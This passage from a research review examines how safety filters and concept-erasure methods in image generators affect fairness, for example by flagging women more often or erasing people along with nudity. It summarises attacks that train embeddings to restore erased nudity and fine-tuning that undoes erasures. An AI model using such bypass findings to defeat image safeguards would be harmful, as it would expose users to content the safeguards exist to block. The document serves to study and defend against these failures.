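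The filter also worked against provenance goals. Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any type of website, 20 percentage points above the next. A developer who selects for well-matched captions may therefore get a larger share of images that their owners sell under license. Among about 400,000 pairs from websites that the researchers could categorize, the earlier safety filter had missed 211 with sexually explicit captions, and 11 of those also passed the CLIP filter.

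### What stricter filtering achieves

Filtering makes generators safer, but with diminishing returns. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same model on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. When 9.6% of the training images were unsafe, 26.4% of the model's outputs were unsafe, and when none were, 16.6% of outputs still were. Nine-tenths of the test prompts were meant to elicit unsafe images. On harmless prompts, about 1% of outputs were unsafe, whatever the training data.

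The researchers then kept only images that all four classifiers labeled safe. This discarded another 14.7% of the data but lowered the share of unsafe outputs only to 13.6%. Most of the discarded images were flagged by only one classifier. Just 1.0% of the images were flagged by two or more of the three additional classifiers.

Filtering did not measurably worsen FID or CLIP score. However, the main experiments measured only safety and quality, not who appeared in the discarded images. The strict filter removed about three times the share of data that OpenAI's did, with most removals based on one classifier. It could have skewed the mix of people in the remaining data without affecting either score.

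### Filters on finished images

A safety checker applies the same kind of classifier to a model's output. Hao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) studied such a filter at Google in *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models*. They generated 40,904 images from 10,226 prompts, about half of which deliberately sought harmful content. Software scored each image for sexual content and labeled the apparent gender of the people in it. The researchers then calculated the effect of blocking the 5% of images with the highest scores. The cutoff was low, about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the model was trained on filtered data.

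When the prompt did not specify gender, as in "a doctor sits in an office", the filter would block 4.8% of images of feminine-presenting people and 3.1% of images of masculine-presenting people. If the model generated equal numbers of images of each group, the share showing feminine-presenting people would fall only from 50% to 49.6% after filtering, even though the filter would block those images about 1.5 times as often. A developer who counts only the people in the final images would miss this difference.

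The gap disappeared when the prompt specified a gender. The filter would block 3.6% of the feminine images and 3.7% of the masculine ones. In matched pairs of prompts that described the same scene and differed only in the word "female" or "male", the gap reversed, and the filter would block 1.2% of the women's images and 2.4% of the men's. Hao and colleagues considered this result fair because the rates differed by only about one percentage point. But the filter would block men's images twice as often, which is a larger ratio than for prompts that didn't specify a gender.

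The choice of prompts may explain the reversal. The model tended to draw women for sexual prompts and men for violent ones. If suggestive prompts produced more of the women than the men in the first comparison, the filter would block images of women more often even if it treated both groups alike. Matched pairs avoid this problem by requesting the same scene for women and men.

The same pattern makes debiasing risky. Men outnumbered women overall, but women were already overrepresented in sexual images, so a developer who added women to every prompt would add them to those images too. Hao and colleagues recommend balancing the genders separately for each prompt and designing filters to minimize the difference in block rates between groups, as well as to catch unsafe images.

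Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023), in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, examined Stable Diffusion's safety checker. They created PHASE, a set of human labels for the apparent gender, age and ethnicity of people in photographs from Google Conceptual Captions, a large web collection. They used the captions of 4,614 of these photographs as prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Women accounted for 35.04% of the original photographs, but 51.61% of those whose captions produced an image that the checker flagged.

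These percentages come from very few images. The researchers mention 36 flagged images, but their percentages fit a total of 31, including 16 from photographs of women and 11 from photographs of men. The set contained 1,617 photographs of women and 1,950 of men, so the flag rates were about 1.0% and 0.6%. If the two rates were equal, about 12 of these 27 flagged images would be expected to come from photographs of women, and 16 or more would occur by chance roughly one time in ten. This is weak evidence of a difference.

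### Biased filters or sexualized images

Garcia and colleagues could not determine whether the checker was more likely to flag women or Stable Diffusion was more likely to sexualize them. OpenAI's two proposed causes raise the same question about training data, and block rates alone cannot answer it. For any group,

block rate = u·t + (1 − u)·f

where u is the share of the group's images that are really unsafe, t is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the share of safe images that it flags by mistake. The share u is also called the base rate. If the filter catches 90% of unsafe images, two quite different situations would produce the block rates from the Google study:

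| | Unsafe images (women / men) | False alarms (women / men) | Blocked (women / men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The images differ | 4.3% / 2.4% | 1% / 1% | 4.8% / 3.1% |
| The filter is biased | 2% / 2% | 3.1% / 1.3% | 4.8% / 3.1% |

Images of women may be blocked more often because the filter is biased, because the generator sexualizes women, or both. A developer can retrain a biased filter. But if the generator sexualizes women, loosening the filter for them would equalize the block rates by letting more sexualized images of women through, so it would be better to change the generator.

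A filter can block images of one group more often because it raises more false alarms for that group or because the model generates more unsafe images of it. Running the filter only on images known to be safe isolates the first cause, since every block is then a false alarm. To measure the second, people can label a sample of generated images without using the filter.

### Testing filters on safe photographs

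Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) ran the first of these tests in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*. They tested three NSFW ("not safe for work") classifiers on more than 22,000 photographs of people from Conceptual Captions and COCO, all of which they treated as safe. The classifiers were Stable Diffusion's checker, which compares an image's CLIP embedding with those of 17 undisclosed concepts; one that the makers of LAION-5B supplied for filtering their dataset; and NSFW-CNN, an older image classifier. The table shows the percentage of the photographs that each one flagged.

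| Classifier | Women, Conceptual Captions | Men, Conceptual Captions | Women, COCO | Men, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's classifier | 18.5% | 0.66% | 5.1% | 0.80% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.246% | 1.235% |
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.21% | 0.83% | 0.24% |

LAION's classifier flagged women in Conceptual Captions 28 times as often as men, although many of the flagged women were just eating, playing sports or posing for a camera. Stable Diffusion's checker flagged women and men at much more similar rates, with almost no gap on COCO. The checker's false alarms may therefore explain only part of the difference in the PHASE audit, if that difference is real.

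To find what caused the false positives, the researchers mapped which parts of each image influenced the result. LAION's classifier relied mainly on faces, especially women's. In one photograph, it reacted to a woman's face rather than to the far more exposed man beside her. Many of the few men whom the classifiers flagged looked feminine or gender-nonconforming. A different weakness of Stable Diffusion's checker was that it also reacted to sausages, bananas and the holes in donuts.

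All three classifiers also flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people. For Stable Diffusion's checker, the rates on Conceptual Captions were 5.2% and 1.6%. Leu and colleagues urge caution about this result because the set contained about eight times as many lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned people. The checker flagged 9.1% of the photographs of children under 15, compared with 4.0% for adults aged 30 to 64. Many of the flagged children were babies in diapers or without clothes.

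Using safe photographs removes the base-rate problem, but the pictures of women and men still differ in other ways. In the PHASE labels, 42.8% of the women and 21% of the men were posing, while 5.1% of the women and 26.9% of the men were playing sports. Part of the gap in false alarms could therefore come from poses and clothing. A cleaner test would use pairs of safe images that differ only in the person's gender, which an image generator could produce. Leu and colleagues also did not measure how many unsafe images the classifiers miss, so the figures do not show which is the better filter overall.

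How much a filter changes the mix of people depends on how many images of each group remain. A gap in block rates doesn't show this, even when the gap is reliable. The next table applies four sets of removal rates to a collection that starts with equal numbers of women and men. The DataComp row uses the gender labels that Hong and colleagues derived from CLIP embeddings.

| Filter | Women's images removed | Men's images removed | Ratio | Women's share afterward |
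|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues, gender not specified | 4.8% | 3.1% | 1.5 | 49.6% |
| DALL·E 2's data filters, by caption word | 14% | 6% | 2.3 | 47.8% |
| DataComp's CLIP filter | 75.1% | 72.4% | 1.04 | 47.4% |
| LAION's classifier, Conceptual Captions | 18.5% | 0.66% | 28 | 45.1% |

DataComp's filter removes images of women and men at nearly the same rate, but it changes the balance between them more than DALL·E 2's filters do because it keeps so few images. A dataset builder should therefore compare the share of each group's images that remains, while the operator of a safety checker also needs to know which groups' images it blocks by mistake.

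### Measuring how often the images are sexualized

Evidence also suggests that the images themselves differ between groups. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) reports that searching LAION-400M, an early set of 400 million image–caption pairs, for words such as "Desi", "Nun" and "Latina" repeatedly returned explicit images, although the dataset's announcement put such content below 1%. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 20% of the captions for "Latina" in Stable Diffusion's training data included explicit terms.

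Measurements of generated images are harder to interpret. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) studies CivitAI, a website where people share image models and the pictures they make with them. The site put 85.44% of the images of women outside its safest browsing level, compared with 73.66% of the images of men. But its ratings rely partly on automatic classifiers, and the paper cites Leu and colleagues' finding that such classifiers misjudge women more often. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* compares detection rates for generated women and men and acknowledges the same weakness. The images of women may well be more sexualized, but these figures cannot show by how much.

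Human labels would avoid the classifiers' errors, but people also disagree about what is unsafe. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) introduces DIVE, a dataset in which people of different genders, ages and ethnicities rate generated images from 0 (safe) to 4 (very unsafe). It compares each group's ratings with those of two automatic classifiers. One of the images came from the prompt "woman in maid outfit". If groups disagree about whether such a picture is safe, the base rate depends on whom the researchers ask. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) warns that the meaning of "NSFW" varies between cultures, and that classifiers may flag some identities or bodies more than others.

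Content classifiers also disagree with one another. Riccio and colleagues tested three of them on contemporary art that had faced censorship and found false-alarm rates from 21.5% to 47.9%. On works from WikiArt, an online art collection, the rates ranged from 7.44% to 35.8%. Switching classifiers could therefore change which pictures of people a generator returns, even if the model and written policy stay the same.

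### Filters on text

Many services also screen the prompt, so a text filter can exclude a group before the model draws anything. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested five text-moderation services, including those of OpenAI and Google. They counted only text that the services should have allowed, which avoids the base-rate problem in the same way as using safe photographs. Their measure for each group is

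false-alarm rate for text about the group / false-alarm rate for all text

A value of 1.5 means that a service wrongly flags text about the group 1.5 times as often as text in general. With slight variation between them, the services wrongly flagged text about seven of the nine groups more often than other text, the exceptions being straight people and Christians. The seven groups were men and white people as well as women, non-white people, LGBT people, non-Christians and people with disabilities.

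The false alarms followed stereotypes. The services tended to flag text about disability as related to self-harm, text about LGBT people as sexual, and text about non-Christians as hateful. Such a filter could therefore block a request for a portrait of a wheelchair user. The researchers tested online comments, film and television material and other writing, but not image prompts. The services made fewer of these errors on text typical of generative AI than on short user comments, so error rates for image prompts could differ.

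Which groups have more of their content removed also depends on the moderation service. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven moderation systems on constructed sentences that combined a group with a hateful phrase. They found that the choice of system largely determines what counts as hate speech. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, the systems agreed more on sentences about race, gender and sexual orientation than on those about education, interests and class. A developer who changes moderation services therefore needs to repeat the fairness tests.

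Filtering is also difficult because the same word can be an insult from an outsider and a friendly term within a group. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) and *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examine how automated moderation handles slurs that communities have reclaimed.

Audits may also understate how much filtering ordinary users encounter. Researchers often test models through programming interfaces, but Lipphardt et al. (2026) found that the web versions of language models moderate content more strictly. An audit of an image service should therefore include the website or app that most people use.

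## Erasing unsafe concepts and the loss of people from images

Unlike adding a filter, erasing the concept of nudity can weaken a model's ability to draw people, because images of nudity almost always show people. This matters for fairness because a developer cannot balance the genders of doctors in a model's images if the images no longer show doctors.

### How ESD erases a concept

Gandikota and colleagues introduced ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) in 2023, and later studies often use it as a baseline. UCE solves a single equation, but ESD fine-tunes the model, continuing its training briefly with a new objective. The developer supplies only the name of the concept to erase, such as "nudity".

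The objective starts from P(x), the probability that the original model produces an image x. The new model should have probabilities

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c | x)^η

where P(c | x) is the probability that the image shows the concept c, and η sets the strength of the erasure. Images that clearly show nudity become less likely relative to the rest. By Bayes' rule, P(c | x) equals P(x | c)P(c)/P(x). Substituting this, taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to x gives

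∇log P_new(x) = ∇log P(x) − η[∇log P(x | c) − ∇log P(x)]

A diffusion model's noise prediction is an estimate of this kind of gradient, up to a scaling factor. ESD can therefore replace the gradients with noise predictions from a frozen copy of the original model, marked here with an asterisk. The model in training minimizes

‖ε̂(c) − (ε̂\*(none) − η[ε̂\*(c) − ε̂\*(none)])‖²

The training target is classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed. Suppose the frozen copy predicts 2 for one number in the latent without a prompt, and 5 with the prompt "nudity". The difference is 3, so with η = 1 the target is 2 − 3 = −1. After training, the prompt "nudity" steers the picture away from nudity about as strongly as it used to steer toward it.

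The method needs no training images. At each of 1,000 steps, the model being trained partly generates an image for "nudity", and the frozen copy makes its two predictions for that unfinished image. Gandikota and colleagues use the ESD-u variant for nudity, and with η = 1 it cut the number of images with exposed body parts on the I2P prompts from 796 to 134 (83%). In the later comparison with UCE, ESD-u's reduction was 64%, so results for the same method vary between experiments.

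Stronger erasure removed more nudity but did more damage to the models' ability to generate other things. The researchers measured this damage by prompting the edited models for ten kinds of ordinary object, such as churches and golf balls, and running an image classifier on the results.

| Strength η | Reduction in nudity | Reduction in accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
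| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising η from 1 to 10 removes another 9% of the original nudity but also another 27% of the accuracy on objects. ESD has little protection against this damage because its loss has no term for preserving the concepts that should stay the same.

### Why "nudity" and "person" are hard to separate

The bracketed term in ESD's loss is the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt "nudity". With the prompt, the model draws a person with bare skin, while without it the model might draw a landscape or a living room. The difference therefore probably includes the person as well as the bare skin, and ESD trains the model to move away from both.

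In *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish words that a developer should erase along with "nudity", such as "naked", from harmless words that often accompany it, such as "person". They suggest that models like CLIP place concepts that occur together in overlapping regions of the embedding space. In video generators, too, *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) describes nudity as "deeply entangled with human structure" and hard to suppress without harming the generation of people in general.

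### Counting the people who remain

Because the usual nudity test cannot detect this damage, Kim and colleagues propose the CARE score, named after the "co-occurring associated retained concepts" in their title. To test whether a model can still draw a person, they give it prompts such as "a person depicted in plain profile portrait". They use CLIP to compare each image with the word "person" and with 80 unrelated object labels from COCO. The score is the share of images for which "person" is the best match.

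To check the CARE score, people looked at images from five models and recorded whether each showed a person, stars or fresh water, depending on the erased concept. Their counts had a correlation of 0.905 with the CARE scores. The main exception was STEREO, an erasure method that often produced degraded, barely recognizable people. Its low CARE score therefore partly reflects badly drawn people rather than missing ones.

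The next table shows selected results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The nudity columns give the percentage of images that NudeNet flagged when the model was given 88 I2P prompts that tend to produce nudity. In the attack, someone trains a new embedding to make the erased model produce nudity again.

| Method | Nudity | Nudity under attack | FID | CARE score, "person" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35% | 57% | 14.12 | 0.97 |
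| MACE | 0% | 62% | 12.70 | 0.95 |
| ESD | 3% | 53% | 13.75 | 0.89 |
| UCE | 2% | 45% | 14.31 | 0.83 |
| AGE | 0% | 27% | 11.25 | 0.79 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24% | 65% | 15.53 | 0.36 |
| STEREO | 0% | 20% | 17.83 | 0.11 |
| ReCARE | 0% | 11% | 13.85 | 0.94 |

ESD loses a few of the people in generated images, while AdvUnlearn and STEREO lose most of them. To resist attacks, AdvUnlearn fine-tunes the text encoder on prompts designed to defeat the erasure, and STEREO searches for embeddings that bring the concept back and then erases those too. A company that chose STEREO for its excellent results on nudity alone would get a generator that can hardly draw a recognizable person.

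FID is a poor indicator of such losses. AdvUnlearn's FID is only 1.41 worse than the original model's, although its score for "person" fell by more than half. AGE, which chooses related concepts to preserve, has the best FID in the table but a lower CARE score than ESD.

Some of the figures should be treated with caution. AdvUnlearn's 24% is strange, because a different attack, which alters the wording of the prompt, produced nudity in only 1% of its images. Other tables in the paper give different CARE scores for some methods, such as 0.56 for AGE and 0.91 for UCE, though the scores for ESD, AdvUnlearn and STEREO are the same throughout. Kim and colleagues repeated the test with SigLIP, another model that matches images with text, and concluded that the ranking of the methods stayed the same. Their figures do not support this, because AdvUnlearn, one of the worst methods under CLIP, scores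 0.80 with SigLIP, well above the original model's 0.47. The human counts are better evidence that people disappear from the images.

The damage also depends on the word in the prompt. Kim and colleagues calculated CARE scores for ten words related to people, including these four:

| Word | AGE | AdvUnlearn | STEREO | ReCARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "person" | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| "human" | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.92 |
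| "woman" | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| "lady" | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.94 |

AdvUnlearn responds fairly well to "woman" but poorly to "person" and "human". This complicates debiasing, which is meant for prompts that don't specify gender. None of the ten words refers specifically to men, so the results cannot show whether erasing nudity affects women and men differently. A high score for "woman" also does not prove that the pictures show women, because the competing labels are things like bicycles and pizzas, and a picture of a man might pass.

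### Thorough erasure and its costs

MACE's results are almost the opposite of STEREO's. It keeps people and removes nudity from ordinary outputs, but the attack brings the nudity back. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to understand such differences. Some methods mainly redirect the prompt, so the model avoids the concept but can still draw it. Others make the concept itself unlikely to be generated, which resists attacks better but can do more damage to related concepts.

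They tested seven methods on ten kinds of object and three art styles. After UCE, a trained embedding brought the erased concept back in 71.2% of images, and a classifier still recognized unrelated concepts 75.0% of the time. After STEREO, the figures were 6.3% and 52.8%. After gradient ascent, which trains the model to be worse at the concept, they were 0.6% and 52.2%. They did not test nudity, but STEREO's loss of people fits this pattern of more thorough erasure doing more damage to unrelated concepts.

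The trade-off is not strict. In Kim and colleagues' results, AdvUnlearn loses many more people than MACE and is no better at resisting the attack with a trained embedding. The replacement a method uses for the erased concept may also matter. *EMMA*, a benchmark for erasure methods (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026), reports that MACE replaces unsafe concepts with the phrase "a person in a neutral and safe situation". This probably helps it keep people in its images. ESD steers away from nudity without specifying a replacement.

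Erasing an artist's style can remove subjects in the same way. After erasing Van Gogh's style, Kim and colleagues tested whether the model could still draw stars, which often appear in its imitations of Van Gogh. The original model scored 0.89 for "stars", and MACE scored 0.05. FID improved from 14.12 to 12.60, so a developer who relied on it would have thought the edit harmless. STEREO scored 0.31 for "stars", and most other methods stayed above 0.7. An edit made for a provenance goal can remove something that belongs to no artist. Erasing a portrait painter's style might make the model worse at drawing people, but Kim and colleagues tested only Van Gogh.

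### ReCARE

Kim and colleagues' remedy, ReCARE, builds its own preserve set from pictures of the concept to be erased. For nudity, it works as follows:

1. The original model generates 500 images from the prompt "A photo of a nude person".
2. CLIP finds the 50 words that best match each image, and the program keeps the 100 that appear most often.
3. The program removes the part of each word's embedding that points in the direction of "nudity" and measures the length of what is left. In the earlier two-dimensional example, this length is 0.8 for "woman" and 0.6 for "swimmer".
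4. It sorts the words into six clusters. It discards the cluster closest to "nudity", with words such as "naked", and the one farthest away, with irrelevant words such as the name "Scarlett".
5. It removes any remaining words that still resemble "nudity" too closely, such as "stripped" and "body".

This typically leaves 40 to 70 words, including "person", "figure" and "woman". Fine-tuning then trains the model to match the original model's noise predictions for prompts made from these preserved words. For "nudity", it trains the model to match the original model's prediction for the preserved words, minus the direction of nudity. Because this target starts from words for people instead of the empty prompt ESD uses, "nudity" now steers the model toward ordinary pictures of people. ReCARE uses the same target for embeddings trained to bring nudity back, much as STEREO searches for such embeddings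 before erasing them.

The resulting model had a CARE score of 0.94 for "person", compared with 0.97 for the original. NudeNet flagged none of the 440 test images, but flagged 11% under the attack. Training took about 28 minutes.

The test that produced this zero counted exposed buttocks, anuses, female breasts and female genitalia, but not male genitalia, so it does not show that all nudity has gone. On the full set of I2P prompts, with male body parts included, detections fell from 209 to 37. Detections of exposed female breasts fell from 103 to 7, but those of male genitalia fell only from 49 to 22. Some of those 22 may be false alarms, which Gandikota and colleagues found to be more common for this category.

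The choice of preserved words strongly affects how often people still appear in images. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues gave STEREO different words to preserve and used an object detector to look for people in its images for "A person". The detection rate was 44% when they preserved ImageNet's labels, which mostly name objects and animals, 64% when they preserved "person", and 92% when they preserved "figure". The reason "figure" protects people better than "person" is not obvious, so a developer who writes a preserve set by hand should test several wordings.

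ReCARE's selection steps seem to help too. Without steps 4 and 5, the CARE score was 0.88 and the attack succeeded 27% of the time. But small differences in these scores may be noise. As Kim and colleagues increased the weight on preservation from 0.5 to 1.5, the CARE scores were 0.88, 0.85, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.82, although more weight should preserve people better. They give no margins of error. The gap between ESD (0.89) and ReCARE (0.94) is smaller than this variation, but the gaps to AdvUnlearn and STEREO are much larger.

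### Neighboring concepts and leaked attributes

Erasure can also harm concepts similar to the target. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested six erasure methods with 5,056 prompts. They combined 79 everyday objects with sizes, colors and materials, as in "small red metallic chair", and generated four images per prompt.

In 92% of images made before erasure, CLIP recognized the objects that should be preserved. Afterward, it recognized them in 53% to 67%, depending on the method, and recognition fell further for concepts closer to the erased one. For example, after four of the methods erased "cup", recognition of wine glasses fell from 91% to between 41% and 47%. In the examples shown, the model could not draw a blue chair after any of the methods erased "blue couch".

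Wei and colleagues found the same tendency but much smaller losses. After ESD erased an object, the model still drew 87.8% of randomly chosen objects and 74.6% of similar ones, down from about 94% for both. For UCE, the figures were 93.4% and 86.0%. Saha and colleagues' more complicated prompts may explain part of the difference. Wei and colleagues also found that erasing unsafe concepts affected harmless ones that resemble them, such as "intimacy". With ESD, the model's success rate on these harmless concepts fell from 63.1% to 48.0%, while its rate on random objects fell only from 95.1% to 92.2%. The losses were larger when the methods erased art styles.

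Saha and colleagues also found that attributes can move from the erased object to another one. They used prompts with two objects, such as "an image of a wooden bench and a bird". The original model already gave the attribute to the wrong object in 35% of cases. After the first object was erased, this rose to between 52% and 61%. Attention maps suggest that the word "wooden" still affects the image and, without a bench to attach to, shifts to the bird, producing a wooden bird. Attributes describing size moved most often.

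Descriptions of people could leak in a similar way. If a prompt describes a woman's clothes or skin tone and the erasure suppresses the woman, those words may affect something else in the scene. This is only a possibility, because Saha and colleagues left people out of their set of objects, and Wei and colleagues excluded the category "person" from the objects in EMMA.

### Does erasure make the remaining people less diverse?

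The EMMA benchmark tests for gender and ethnicity bias. It covers 206 concepts: 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 brand logos and seven kinds of unsafe content. Wei and colleagues used it to evaluate five erasure methods (CA, ESD, UCE, MACE and FMN) and measured bias after erasing 45 of the concepts, including all seven unsafe ones.

They did not count men and women. Instead, they generated images from matching prompts, such as "a person walking down a street while holding an umbrella" and the same sentence with "a man" or "a woman". For gender, the bias score is the average of

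similarity(neutral image, man's image) − similarity(neutral image, woman's image)

A positive score means that the picture of "a person" looks more like the picture of a man. If the two similarities are 0.80 and 0.79, for example, the score is 0.01. For ethnicity, the researchers compared the neutral image with images of White people and with images of Black or Asian people. They measured similarity with CLIP, which compares the content of the images, and with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares visual structure such as patterns of light and dark.

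Wei and colleagues write that ESD consistently amplifies both gender and ethnic bias. Their own scores support only part of this:

| Concepts erased by ESD | Gender, CLIP | Black, CLIP | Asian, CLIP | Gender, SSIM | Black, SSIM | Asian, SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.005 | 0.031 | 0.021 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.026 |
| Objects | 0.014 | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.016 |
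| Celebrities | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.017 | 0.047 | 0.037 | 0.005 |
| Art styles | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.015 | 0.052 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
| Unsafe content | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.010 |
| Logos | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.039 | 0.020 |

With CLIP, the gender score rises in all five domains, while seven of the ten ethnicity scores fall and three stay the same. With SSIM, all ten ethnicity scores fall, and the gender score rises only for art styles, by 0.001. On these figures, ESD may have made neutral prompts slightly more male, but it did not increase the bias toward White people.

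The results for unsafe content are the most relevant to the conflict between content restriction and fairness. These are the CLIP scores for all five methods. FMN has a separate baseline because the researchers applied it to Stable Diffusion 2.1 instead of 1.4.

| Model | Gender | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.005 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| CA | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.026 |
| ESD | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
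| UCE | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| MACE | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.009 | 0.052 | 0.067 |
| FMN | −0.002 | 0.034 | 0.037 |

All four methods applied to version 1.4 raise the gender score, by between 0.001 and 0.006. With SSIM, CA and MACE raise it, while ESD and UCE lower it. Each gender comparison uses only 15 sets of prompts with ten images per prompt, and the researchers give no margins of error, so differences this small could be chance. They acknowledge that the averages look small but argue that individual cases can differ visibly. In one example, after ESD erased "clock", pictures of "people" riding an elephant looked more like the pictures of men, but a few selected examples cannot show how often this happens.

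The score is also hard to interpret for a model that has trouble drawing people. If an edit removed the people from all the pictures, the neutral image would be about equally similar to the man's and the woman's images, so the bias score would be close to zero and the model would appear fair. FMN, the only method that consistently reduced bias, may have benefited from this effect. Wei and colleagues attribute its result partly to its more biased starting model. But after FMN erased unsafe concepts, its success rate on random objects fell from 94.6% to 77.2%, so general damage to the pictures could have contributed. Counting the people in the images before comparing their apparent gender and ethnicity would distinguish between the two explanations.

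## Blocked content that returns after debiasing or other later changes

Erasing nudity from a model can damage its pictures of people, and a later change meant to improve those pictures could bring nudity back. Debiasing might do this by weakening the erasure, or by leading a model that tends to sexualize women to produce more pictures of them. Researchers have measured parts of both processes, but not whether debiasing itself brings nudity back.

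### Erased concepts that return after fine-tuning

Developers may erase a concept from a model and later fine-tune the model on new images. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested whether erasures survive this fine-tuning, and many did not. They use the term "concept resurgence" for the return of an erased concept after a later, unrelated change.

They applied ESD, UCE, MACE and four other erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of these four, SDD retrains the model much as ESD does, SalUn and SHS retrain only the weights most closely tied to the concept, and EraseDiff is another retraining method. The concepts to erase were 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), and unsafe content, which included hate, harassment, violence and self-harm but not nudity.

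The researchers then fine-tuned each model on harmless images of the same general kind, usually for 1,000 steps. After erasing the 100 celebrities, for example, they used 250 images of ten other celebrities. The table shows how often automatic classifiers detected the erased concept before and after this fine-tuning.

| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
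| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 0% → 10.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0% → 10.0% | 0% → 35.5% | – |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0% → 36.7% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 0% → 13.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 0% → 10.0% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
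| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

SDD has no figure for unsafe content because erasing that content left the model unable to generate images. The Iron Man results come from only five prompts and have wide margins of error.

UCE looks the most stable, and the researchers suspect that its direct edit to the cross-attention matrices is harder to undo than retraining. But little unsafe content came back because UCE had removed little of it. The test prompts had originally produced inappropriate images at least 70% of the time, and they still did so 64.9% of the time after UCE. MACE removed much more and kept most of that improvement. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, ESD cut unsafe content to 15.5%, but fine-tuning raised it to 78.0%.

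Erased objects also appeared in response to unrelated prompts. In one case, a prompt for an airplane produced a car, which the researchers had erased. Across 2,000 prompts for objects the model was supposed to keep, this happened with UCE, MACE, SDD and ESD at average rates below 1%. It never happened with SalUn, SHS or EraseDiff, although direct prompts brought back most of what those three methods had erased. The researchers ran this test only with objects, so the rate for unsafe content is unknown.

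Suriyakumar and colleagues varied the number of celebrities and objects they erased, and found that erasing more at once made resurgence clearly worse for ESD but not for the other six methods. They could not run this comparison for fictional characters, because erasing more than one badly damaged the model's ability to draw the others.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), a separate team from ReCARE's, found in *Safety Alignment Backfires* that nudity returned after they erased it with ESD and then fine-tuned the model on pictures of Pokémon cartoon creatures. For each step, they either adjusted the whole model or used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on.

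| Erasure | Fine-tuning | Unsafe images | Images with nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | Whole model | 9.2% → 13.6% | 1.8% → 2.9% |
| Whole model | LoRA | 9.2% → 8.9% | 1.8% → 2.3% |
| LoRA | LoRA | 3.9% → 20.0% | 0.7% → 5.8% |

Nudity increased in all three cases, though only by about half a percentage point in one. The erasure that had removed the most unsafe content also had the largest reversal. Unsafe images became more common early in the fine-tuning, before the model had learned the cartoon style. The researchers infer that training first moved the weights back toward their original values.

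Further training also made the newer model FLUX.1 produce more signatures, which is a provenance problem. When prompts asked for a signature, the model originally put one in only 3% of its images. After 2,000 steps of training on Pokémon pictures, none of which contained signatures, it put one in 25%. FLUX.1's developers may have suppressed signatures and the training may have undone this, but they have not published how they aligned the model.

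### How a debiasing edit could undo an erasure

The two-dimensional example used earlier for UCE can show how debiasing might have the same effect. "Nudity" is (1, 0) and "woman" is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a developer erases "nudity" completely and preserves nothing else. The new matrix deletes the first coordinate of every concept, so "woman" becomes (0, 0.8). The model now draws women poorly, and a second edit restores "woman" to its old output. The smallest change to the matrix that does this also shifts "nudity", by

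(0.6, 0) × 0.6 = (0.36, 0)

where the second 0.6 is the overlap between the two embeddings.

| Concept | Original | After erasure | After restoring "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nudity" | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.36, 0) |
| "woman" | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |

The developer edited only "woman", but 36% of "nudity" returned. Adding "nudity" to the second edit's preserve set would have kept that figure at zero.

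Suriyakumar and colleagues analyze a simplified, linear diffusion model to explain why resurgence occurs. Let C be the set of directions that the erasure removed, and S the set of directions in which the new images push the weights. If the erasure was complete, the part of the fine-tuning gradient that falls within C is at least

2√(1 − αₜ) · √γ

Here 1 − αₜ is larger at noisier steps, and γ measures the overlap between S and C. Even a small gradient can change the weights considerably if the new images vary little along C, because the data then constrain them only weakly.

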